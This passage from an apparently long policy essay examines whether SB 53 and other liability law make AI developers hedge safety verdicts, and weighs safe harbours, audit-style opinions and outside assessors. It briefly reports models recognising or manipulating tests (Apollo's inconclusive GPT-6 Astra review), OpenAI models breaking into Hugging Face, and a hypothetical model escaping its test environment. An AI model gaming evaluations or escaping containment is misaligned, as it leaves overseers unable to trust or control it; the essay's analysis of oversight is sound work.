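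Developers might have been preparing for liability before SB 53. California's governor vetoed a stricter frontier AI bill, SB 1047, in September 2024, but nobody could be sure that the next one would fail. Anthropic's own rules are a simpler explanation for its precautionary approach. Version 2.0 of its policy, from October 2024, replaced tests specified in advance with a requirement for "an affirmative case that models are sufficiently far from Capability Thresholds". Under that rule, the safeguards apply unless the developer can show that the model is safely below the threshold, so a finding of "we cannot rule it out" is enough to require them.

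Those consequences can include turning away legitimate researchers. Anthropic launched a later model, Fable 5, with almost all biology queries blocked because dangerous requests are hard to separate from ordinary research. A company that wanted only legally safe wording wouldn't need to block them. The approach can also increase legal exposure. OpenAI's precautionary rating of GPT-5.3-Codex led to the accusation that the company had skipped the required safeguards.

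Precaution does have a drawback for readers. Once a developer has put safeguards in place without knowing whether the model is dangerous, it has less reason to pay for a large trial that would settle the question. It may therefore keep writing "cannot rule out" in its reports for longer than necessary.

### Softer promises

SB 53 excuses a false statement that was honest and reasonable, but not a developer's failure to follow its own safety framework. A company worried about the act would therefore soften its promises before its conclusions about safety. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did become softer, but this began long before the act. The changelog in the policy's July 2026 edition lists the main steps.

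| Version | Date | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Replaces several fixed testing rules with general requirements; requires an affirmative case that a model is far from each threshold |
| 2.1 | March 2025 | Drops a promise to define tests for the next safety level in advance; adds a weapons threshold |
| 2.2 | May 2025 | Excludes sophisticated insiders from the attackers that one security standard must stop |
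| 3.0 | February 2026 | Separates the company's plans from its recommendations for the industry; introduces Risk Reports |
| 3.1 to 3.4 | April to July 2026 | Redefine the thresholds for automated research and new weapons; expand external review and disclosure of redactions |

In version 3.0, Anthropic withdrew its version 2 commitment to reduce its models' risks to acceptable levels whatever its competitors did. It now recommends industry-wide standards but says it cannot commit to meeting them alone. It also publishes a roadmap of safety goals, which are "not hard commitments but rather public goals".

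The company also avoids guarantees. It expects to keep meeting its recommended standard for known weapons but says it "cannot make guarantees", because attackers adapt. It gives a similar warning about misalignment, because models may learn to detect and manipulate tests. For AI that can automate research, the company says it "cannot unilaterally make guarantees about the safety level of AI this advanced".

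In a footnote, Anthropic says it uses "catastrophic risk" to mean the most severe harms, such as "existential threats or fundamental destabilization of global systems", and doesn't adopt any law's definition of the term. It says it addresses SB 53's thresholds in separate compliance documents. The February Risk Report has almost the same footnote.

The difference between the definitions is large. If someone used Claude in an attack that killed 200 people, SB 53 would count it as a catastrophe, because the act's threshold is 50 deaths or serious injuries. But the attack might not destabilise any global system, so Anthropic could argue that its "very low" rating referred only to larger harms. A reader who knew only the legal definition would have misunderstood the rating. The act still covers the policy despite the footnote. Almost any event that threatened humanity would also meet SB 53's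 lower threshold, so a false rating of that risk could still break the ban on false statements.

This footnote is the clearest textual sign that the law has influenced how Anthropic writes. The company also has a second document for legal purposes, its Frontier Compliance Framework, and it reported tests under both documents in the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. In May, OpenAI similarly separated its Frontier Governance Framework from its more detailed Preparedness Framework. Both companies thus separated the document they can be penalised for breaching from the one that contains more of their safety thinking, and liability explains this better than scientific uncertainty does.

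Liability explains less of the softer language in the policy itself. Version 3.0 took effect less than eight weeks after SB 53, but Anthropic gives competition as its reason. It argues that if one developer paused to add safeguards while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace, and that argument would apply without any law. The trend towards flexibility also dates to October 2024, when Anthropic said that its more specific testing methods could quickly become outdated. The "not hard commitments" sentence and the refusals to give guarantees are the same in version 3.4 as in version 3.0, so preparing for the share offering doesn't seem to have affected them.

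Version 3.0 also commits Anthropic to new public statements that could prove wrong. Anthropic intends its Risk Reports to be "direct, candid, and informative" and promises to acknowledge when a model poses significant risk in absolute terms, even if competitors' models are just as dangerous. A lawyer who wanted only to limit liability would be unlikely to add a duty to publish an overall verdict every three to six months.

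Some definitions became more precise at the same time. In February, Anthropic's threshold for new weapons was AI that could "significantly help" groups such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing to cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19. In May, Anthropic changed this to AI that can substitute for scarce human expertise. Its example is a team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs that would otherwise have to recruit one of perhaps a few hundred leading specialists. The new version also lowers the required damage to a level comparable to that of COVID-19.

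The newer threshold is easier to test, but it covers fewer routes to a weapon, and Mowshowitz worries about the ones it omits. He also doubts that developers will treat any threshold as binding. If a model technically crossed one but seemed harmless, he expects the company would change the definition. A testable threshold is of limited use if the developer can rewrite it when a model gets close, though Anthropic at least publishes each change and the reasons for it.

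### Counting hedges

Outside reviewers such as AI Lab Watch have checked whether safety reports justify their conclusions, but that doesn't show whether the reports hedge more than they used to. Counting words such as "may", "believe" and "likely" in each year's reports would be a misleading measure, because a report that listed only test scores would contain fewer hedges but no conclusions. In February's summary of four risks, Anthropic used "believe", "think" or "judge" in describing the model's abilities for three of them, yet it gave a rating for all four.

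The mix of documents has changed too. Anthropic published no Risk Reports before 2026. These reports contain long arguments about uncertain threats, so they would raise the count even if the company's system cards were worded as before.

A better study would take the main conclusion about each risk from every report and have two people classify it without knowing its date or author. It would then compare models that were about equally close to the threshold. Otherwise it would record more hedging in 2025 than in 2024 because the models had become capable enough that it was hard to tell whether they had crossed it. The study should also record whether each report names evidence that would change its conclusion, since a count of hedging words would miss this. For example, Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview has a section called "Observations that could change our risk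 assessment".

### Other explanations

Saturated tests can lead developers to hedge even without legal pressure. If experts judge that any dangerous model would score at least 80 on a 100-question biology test, a model that scores 40 is below the danger line. A model that scores 97 might be dangerous, or it might know a lot of biology without being able to guide a novice through laboratory work. The test can't show that a model is dangerous, and once models score 80 or higher, it can't rule danger out either. Until the developer builds a harder test, "we cannot rule it out" is the accurate conclusion.

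Models that recognise tests cause a related problem. Apollo Research, a safety organisation that evaluates models, examined GPT-6 Astra and reached no conclusion about whether it was aligned with its developer's intentions. According to 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese article from October 2026, Apollo reasoned that Astra recognised tests so often, and Apollo had so little time for testing, that good behaviour could not show whether the model was aligned.

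Apollo is a useful comparison because it does not face the developers' legal risks. SB 53's ban covers only companies that train frontier models, and Apollo has no chatbot or listed shares to sell. METR is in a similar position, and it also hedged when it assessed how fast AI was accelerating Anthropic's research. If organisations with little to fear from lawsuits hedge on the same questions, much of the developers' hedging is probably honest. However, outside evaluators depend on developers for access and may have their own reasons to be cautious.

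Competition could also lead to hedging by leaving less time for tests. Anthropic's argument about competitors explains why it weakened its promises, but not why it would hedge its findings. Shorter testing could explain that, because a team with a week to test a model will have wider margins of error than one with three months. Apollo's complaint about the short testing window supports this explanation.

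The effect of publicity is harder to assess. Anthropic's change from "very low" to "low" was itself reported as news, and Axios summarised the whole August report as finding that the worst risks were still low but not as low as before. A communications team might therefore prefer ratings that attract less coverage. But a team with enough control to influence the ratings would probably also have tried to keep mention of 133 million unfiltered conversations out of the report.

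### What insiders have said

The most direct evidence would be testimony from people who draft safety reports. David Robinson led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework and oversaw the safety reports for 12 launches. He resigned in autumn 2026 and explained why in an essay published in *The Atlantic* on 3 October.

Press accounts of the essay don't mention lawyers weakening his drafts. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blames OpenAI's culture rather than a missing rule, because rushing from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards* (2026) quotes him as writing that the company "has thrived by trial and error". The Chinese account adds that he considers current tests too crude to show whether a model that does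 well on them will behave well in the real world.

Robinson's complaints therefore fit the explanations based on uncertainty and haste. They are only weak evidence against the legal explanation, because he was writing for the public about the danger of catastrophe and had little reason to dwell on edits to a system card. As a former employee, he may also have to keep legal advice confidential. Three weeks before the essay appeared, he had been advertising for a "safety transparency editor", so OpenAI evidently thought the wording of its reports needed specialist attention, but it is unclear from the job title what kind of editing the company wanted.

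Even a clear statement from an insider would need checking against records, as the radiologists' beliefs about lawsuits did. Successive drafts of a report would be better evidence. Anthropic's pilot report went through at least two, one finished in August 2025 and one published in October, and Anthropic's staff and METR reviewed the first. If a court case makes such drafts public, readers will be able to see whether a report's conclusion became vaguer, at what stage, and who asked for the change.

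## How could rules keep verdicts clear without punishing honest error?

A developer that hedges because its tests can't settle the question needs better tests, which liability rules can't provide. Rules can only change what a developer gains by withholding a conclusion it has already reached. Lawmakers could reduce the legal risk of giving an honest verdict, increase the legal risk of being vague, or have someone else reach the verdict.

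### Protecting honest verdicts

A safe harbour would protect a developer from liability for a wrong verdict if it had met certain conditions. These might include setting its threshold before the test, keeping the complete results, and recording its reasoning and any staff objections before publication. SB 53 provides some of this protection by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith. But the exemption doesn't apply to consumer or securities law, and a developer can't be sure beforehand what a court will consider reasonable.

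In the earlier securities example, a hedge cut a developer's expected losses from $5 million to $0.5 million. If a safe harbour did the same for a documented verdict, the developer would have no legal reason to prefer the hedge. Writing its reasons down would cut its expected losses by $4.5 million, whereas breach lawyers seem to see an incentive not to write them down.

Congress tried something similar in 1998, when companies were reluctant to tell customers whether their computers would cope with dates after 1999. Under the Year 2000 Information and Readiness Disclosure Act, anyone suing over a false statement about readiness needed clear and convincing evidence that the company had known it was false, meant to deceive, or been reckless. The act also limited plaintiffs' use of a company's formal readiness disclosures as evidence against it. AI developers would value that protection now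 that nonprofits are quoting the developers' warnings in court. The act did not stop regulators from bringing their own cases or shield SEC filings from securities suits. Its effect on candour is hard to judge because the SEC was also pressing listed companies to report on their readiness.

A safe harbour can also protect a developer that decides to release a model and then assembles documents to justify the decision. Lawmakers could make this harder by requiring developers to submit the threshold and test plan to a regulator before testing starts, as medical researchers register trials before they enrol patients. Whenever a plaintiff alleged bad faith, a court would still have to investigate whether the documents reflected how the developer made its decision, so some expensive lawsuits would remain.

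In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes a larger bargain. A government commission would license several private bodies to set safety standards. A developer could choose one of them, submit to a yearly audit and receive a certificate. People harmed by someone else's misuse of a certified developer's models could not sue the developer in tort, the branch of law that includes negligence. The developer would lose this protection if it was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent. Ball compares AI to the telephone network, whose operators don't have to compensate victims of telephone fraud.

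This would do little for safety verdicts directly, because Ball leaves statutory liability in place, including consumer protection law. A certified developer could still face a case over a false verdict under SB 53 or the securities statutes. But candid reports would become less risky in a negligence suit. If someone used a model in a biological attack, the victims might cite a report in which the developer had admitted doubts about its safeguards. A certified developer would be better protected against such a suit, but deceit, such as hiding those doubts, would forfeit that protection.

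Ball also argues that if the private bodies address another kind of harm, such as algorithmic bias, the law should add a matching safe harbour. By that logic, a body that certified the accuracy of safety verdicts would also have to offer protection from false-statement claims.

The protection would not cover a developer's own use of its models. More than a year before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Ball published the example of a model that escapes from its test environment and commits wrongs against strangers.

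Developers might all choose the most lenient certifier. Under Ball's proposal, the commission could revoke a negligent certifier's licence, and every developer it had certified would lose protection at once. The commission might hesitate to impose such a severe penalty if the certifier's clients included half the industry. Ball also suggests a softer version in which full protection ends above some level of harm, such as $500 million of property damage. Above that level, a court would presume that the developer had taken reasonable care, but a victim could try to prove otherwise. Since SB 53 counts property damage as catastrophic only above $1 billion, this version would let the victims of most catastrophes challenge the developer in court.

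### Requiring a verdict

Auditors of company accounts choose their conclusion from a short list. A law could make developers do the same for each catastrophic risk.

| Opinion | What an auditor means by it | Equivalent in a safety report |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | The accounts are fair in all material respects | The evidence shows that the risk is below the threshold |
| Qualified | The accounts are fair except for a stated problem | The same, except for a stated gap, such as no tests in languages other than English |
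| Adverse | The accounts are seriously wrong as a whole | The risk is above the threshold |
| Disclaimer | The auditor could not get enough evidence to judge | The tests can't show which side of the threshold the model is on |

A developer could still write "we cannot rule it out", but it would have to label that statement a disclaimer, and readers could count its disclaimers. In finance, the SEC generally doesn't accept a listed company's accounts if the auditor has given an adverse opinion or a disclaimer, so the company has a strong reason to give its auditor the missing evidence. An AI regulator could similarly require extra safeguards after a disclaimer. Anthropic and OpenAI have already applied extra safeguards voluntarily in such cases.

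Because of the SEC's rule, nearly every listed company gets an unqualified opinion, and investors have long complained that the standard wording tells them little. American regulators responded in 2017 by requiring auditors to describe the most difficult judgements in each audit alongside the opinion. A developer could likewise publish its weakest assumption beside the label. In the invented trial, that would be the assumption that the stand-in task resembles the real one. A bigger difference from auditing is that the developer would be judging its own model rather than someone else's work.

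### Can a state compel an opinion?

American lawmakers face a constitutional obstacle, because the First Amendment limits the government's power to make a company speak as well as its power to silence one. Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026), in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, set out the three tests that courts use:

- Strict scrutiny is the default. The government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and few laws survive.
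- Intermediate scrutiny applies to commercial speech. The law must directly advance a substantial interest without demanding more than necessary.
- The *Zauderer* test, named after a 1985 case, covers commercial disclosures that are purely factual and uncontroversial. Most laws pass it.

In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), Judge Milan Smith, writing for a Ninth Circuit panel, applied strict scrutiny to a California law that the state called a transparency measure. The law required large social media platforms to report twice a year on whether and how they defined categories such as hate speech and disinformation, with penalties of up to $15,000 per violation per day. Smith reasoned that a platform's existing policies may be commercial speech, but its opinions about them and its reasons for them are not. A platform with no definition could report that it had none, but this made little difference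 to his analysis. A less intrusive law might require a sample of removed posts without an explanation, though Smith did not promise that such a law would survive.

A safety verdict is a company's opinion with reasons attached, so this is a bad sign for compulsory verdicts. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe another Ninth Circuit case that is even closer to compulsory verdicts, in which the court blocked a California law requiring online services to report on the risks their products posed to children, because the law made businesses "opine on" those risks.

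The latest ruling makes a distinction much like the one between a result and a verdict. On 9 November 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel decided a challenge to two California climate laws. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the court let the state require large companies to report emissions from their own operations because these are facts that matter to investors. But it held that a law requiring reports on climate-related financial risk was probably unconstitutional. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) explains that such reports require uncertain predictions and value judgements about how a business should respond. The ruling was preliminary, so either side could still win at trial.

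On this reasoning, a state could probably make the invented developer publish its counts of nine and six successes out of 60, but it would struggle to make the developer state that the remaining risk is acceptable. Requiring the developer to state whether the model had crossed a threshold it defined in advance falls somewhere between. That statement concerns the present abilities of the company's own product and has a factual answer.

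Even that might fail the *Zauderer* test. Sokhansanj and Arnold note that courts have struck down compulsory cancer warnings about the chemicals acrylamide and glyphosate because scientists disagreed about the danger. Experts also disagree about how much AI models help would-be attackers. A verdict form would let the developer choose its own answer, whereas those warnings made companies repeat the state's view. But the climate-risk law also let companies reach their own conclusions, and it still lost in court.

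The first big case about an AI transparency law is still open. California's AB 2013 requires developers to publish high-level summaries of their training data. Elon Musk's company xAI sued, and in March 2026 a federal judge, Jesus Bernal, refused to suspend the law. He criticised xAI's "resort to generalizations and hypotheticals" in his order, quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). He classed the summaries as commercial speech because they help the public compare products. However, he applied the intermediate test rather than the lenient one, and saw "a distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win.

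The Ninth Circuit took up xAI's appeal over California's AB 2013 on 18 November and had not ruled ten days later (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). The Knight Institute, a free-speech organisation at Columbia University, has urged the court to apply a relaxed standard to laws that promote accurate information about products. But AB 2013 requires only facts about training data, so a win for California would not settle whether a state can require companies to give a verdict on safety.

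A state that can't require verdicts could still offer incentives for them. In the climate case, the court named incentives for voluntary disclosure as a less restrictive option. A safe harbour for documented verdicts would be one such incentive.

### Penalising vague wording

The SEC mildly discourages companies from listing risks that could apply to any business. It has required risk factors in annual reports since 2005, and since 2020 companies have had to put generic ones at the end of the section, under the heading "General Risk Factors". If the section runs past 15 pages, the company also has to add a summary of no more than two pages.

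Specific wording seems to help readers. *The Benefits of Specific Risk-Factor Disclosures* (Hope, Hu and Lu, 2016) found that share prices reacted more strongly to annual reports whose risk factors more often named particular people, places, dates and amounts.

A mandate may not be the best way to get such wording. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick?*, compared companies' risk factors from before and after the SEC made them compulsory. While they were voluntary, companies at high risk of a lawsuit wrote more of them, revised them more from year to year and used more readable language. They had reason to take care because meaningful warnings helped them qualify for the safe harbour for forecasts. After the mandate, companies at lower risk caught up. So the rule raised the standard among companies that had made little effort, while the safe harbour had already motivated the high-risk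 ones. Frontier developers now face several lawsuits, so they look more like the high-risk companies.

A rule could test the content of safety reports instead of their tone by requiring developers that write "we cannot rule out" to name a finding that would settle the question and a date by which they expect to have it. OpenAI's August statement about Astra would have come close to passing, because it defined the Critical level and described the work OpenAI had paused.

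Under this rule, "we don't know" would be an acceptable answer if the developer explained how it could find out. That should ease the worry that regulators would be editing scientific prose and punishing honest doubt. Companies might meet the rule by naming tests they never intend to run, so the regulator would need to check whether they delivered the promised findings.

### Telling only the regulator

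A developer may write more plainly in a confidential filing to a regulator. Customers and investors can't rely on a document they never see, so the filing carries little direct risk under consumer or securities law. US bank supervision is similarly confidential. Examiners rate each bank from 1 (best) to 5, and the bank may not publish its rating.

Silicon Valley Bank shows the risk of keeping a regulator's findings confidential. When it failed in March 2023, it had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's review. The examiners had reached fairly clear conclusions, but depositors couldn't see them and supervisors were slow to act on them. An AI regulator could publish a developer's conclusion and keep only the evidence secret. The public could then hold the developer and the regulator to account, but publication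 would also bring back much of the developer's legal risk.

Keeping the reports confidential does not solve the constitutional problem either. Under the California law on risks to children, companies would have given their reports to the attorney general in confidence, but the Ninth Circuit still blocked it.

### Letting outsiders reach the verdict

Assessors that don't sell AI models have less reason to overstate the safety of the models they test. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which California's governor requested, favoured independent checks on companies' safety claims under the motto "trust but verify". It also recommended safe harbours so that outside evaluators don't risk legal trouble for testing models.

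Developers have begun to give outside assessors internal access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six METR staff access similar to that of employees. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy separately provides for outside review of its Risk Reports.

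| Arrangement | What the assessors can see | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports | The report, with redactions only where the law or Anthropic's legal rights require them | Anything except confidential information |
| METR staff at Anthropic | Much of what an employee can see | Their own reports; Anthropic has no veto but can require narrow redactions |
| Four assessors at OpenAI | Material within an agreed scope | Their own findings; OpenAI can redact confidential information and request delays |

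Redactions are the weak point in all three arrangements. The policy deals with this fairly well, because Anthropic asks reviewers to say whether any redacted passage is material to their disagreements with the report. Readers then learn when something important is missing, even if they can't learn what. Reviewers can't have a financial interest in Anthropic, and their revenue shouldn't depend entirely on companies like it.

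But this full review is required only if a Risk Report is heavily redacted and covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated research. Anthropic announced in November that it had met that threshold, based partly on models it expects to build, so it isn't obvious that the review is required for any current model.

Reuters reported in December 2026, in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January, so the auditors could be in place a month before there are agreed standards to audit against.

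Outside evaluators don't always reach a verdict either. Apollo's report on GPT-6 Astra, for example, was inconclusive. But an inconclusive result is more informative when the evaluator had nothing to gain from the model's release, and it pressures the developer to allow more time for testing.

### Who is liable when an assessor is wrong?

A developer that repeats an assessor's verdict is also making that claim. If it advertises that METR found its model safe, it will be responsible under consumer law for the truth of two claims, that METR found this and that the model is safe.

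The assessor's own liability depends on who was hurt and how. In *Bily v. Arthur Young* (1992), the California Supreme Court held that an auditor generally owes a duty of care to its client, not to every investor who reads the audit. Courts have been more willing to allow claims for physical injuries. In 1969, a woman slipped in new shoes, and a California appeal court let her sue the publisher of *Good Housekeeping* because the magazine had given the shoes its seal of approval. She had bought them partly because of the seal, whereas the victims of a biological attack would probably never have heard of the assessor.

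Securities law is stricter. If a company names an expert, with the expert's consent, as having prepared or certified part of its registration statement, section 11 lets investors sue the expert over that part. The expert can defend itself by proving that it investigated reasonably.

Credit-rating agencies show how assessors may react. An SEC rule exempted them from this liability until July 2010, when Congress abolished the exemption because it wanted more careful ratings. The agencies responded by refusing to let companies include their ratings in prospectuses. The SEC required ratings in prospectuses for bonds backed by car loans and similar debts. Sales of those bonds were about to stall, so the SEC's staff quickly allowed companies to issue prospectuses without ratings.

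AI evaluators would probably react the same way, and METR has no evaluation fees to pay for insurance. A sensible compromise would make assessors liable for dishonest or grossly careless work, but not for a competent verdict that turns out to be wrong. Careless assessors might then escape liability too often, which is a reason for someone other than their clients to have the power to revoke their licences, as in Ball's proposal.

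### Rewriting an empty sentence

Whichever rules apply, someone has to write the sentence. The emptiest version of the invented verdict was "The model may offer some help to some users, and we cannot rule out that this help is meaningful." Vishwarupe and colleagues propose a claim inventory that would help to fix it. For each safety claim, authors would list its scope, the evidence needed to check it, who may see that evidence and what remains uncertain. The developer could write instead:

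> Version 2 of the model does not meaningfully help people with no biology training to complete our stand-in planning task. In a trial of 120 people, the model with its safeguards switched off raised their success rate by 5 percentage points over internet search (95% confidence interval −7 to +17). Before the trial, we defined meaningful help as a gain of at least 20 points. We estimate a 5% chance that an outside trial of 1,000 people without such training, finished by 30 June 2027, will find a gain that large. We will review this conclusion on that date, or sooner if we change the model. Outside reviewers can inspect the task and the full results in confidence.

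The 5% combines a calculation and a judgement. The standard error is about 6.0 points for the small trial's estimate and would be about 2.1 for the larger trial's, so the difference between the two results has a standard error of √(6.0² + 2.1²), or about 6.4 points. A gain of 20 points would be 15 points, or roughly 2.4 standard errors, above the observed gain of 5. Chance alone would produce a result that high about 1% of the time. The developer raises the figure to 5% because outsiders may be better at drawing out the model's abilities, as they were with Meta's.

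Some legal risk remains. If the outside trial finds a gain of 30 points, SB 53's exemption should protect the developer unless its staff had privately put the chance at 40%. Honesty is still no defence under consumer law, though a customer could hardly read this paragraph as a promise that the product is safe. The marketing department could turn it into one by shortening it to "does not help build biological weapons". In a prospectus, the trial results and the claim that the developer chose the 20-point line beforehand are statements of fact, so the company could be liable under section 11 for an innocent but material mistake in either.

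The review date creates a legal risk that the empty sentence didn't. If the developer has put that promise in its SB 53 framework and doesn't do the review by 30 June, it could owe a penalty of up to $1 million, however good its intentions. Someone harmed in July could also cite the missed review as evidence of negligence.
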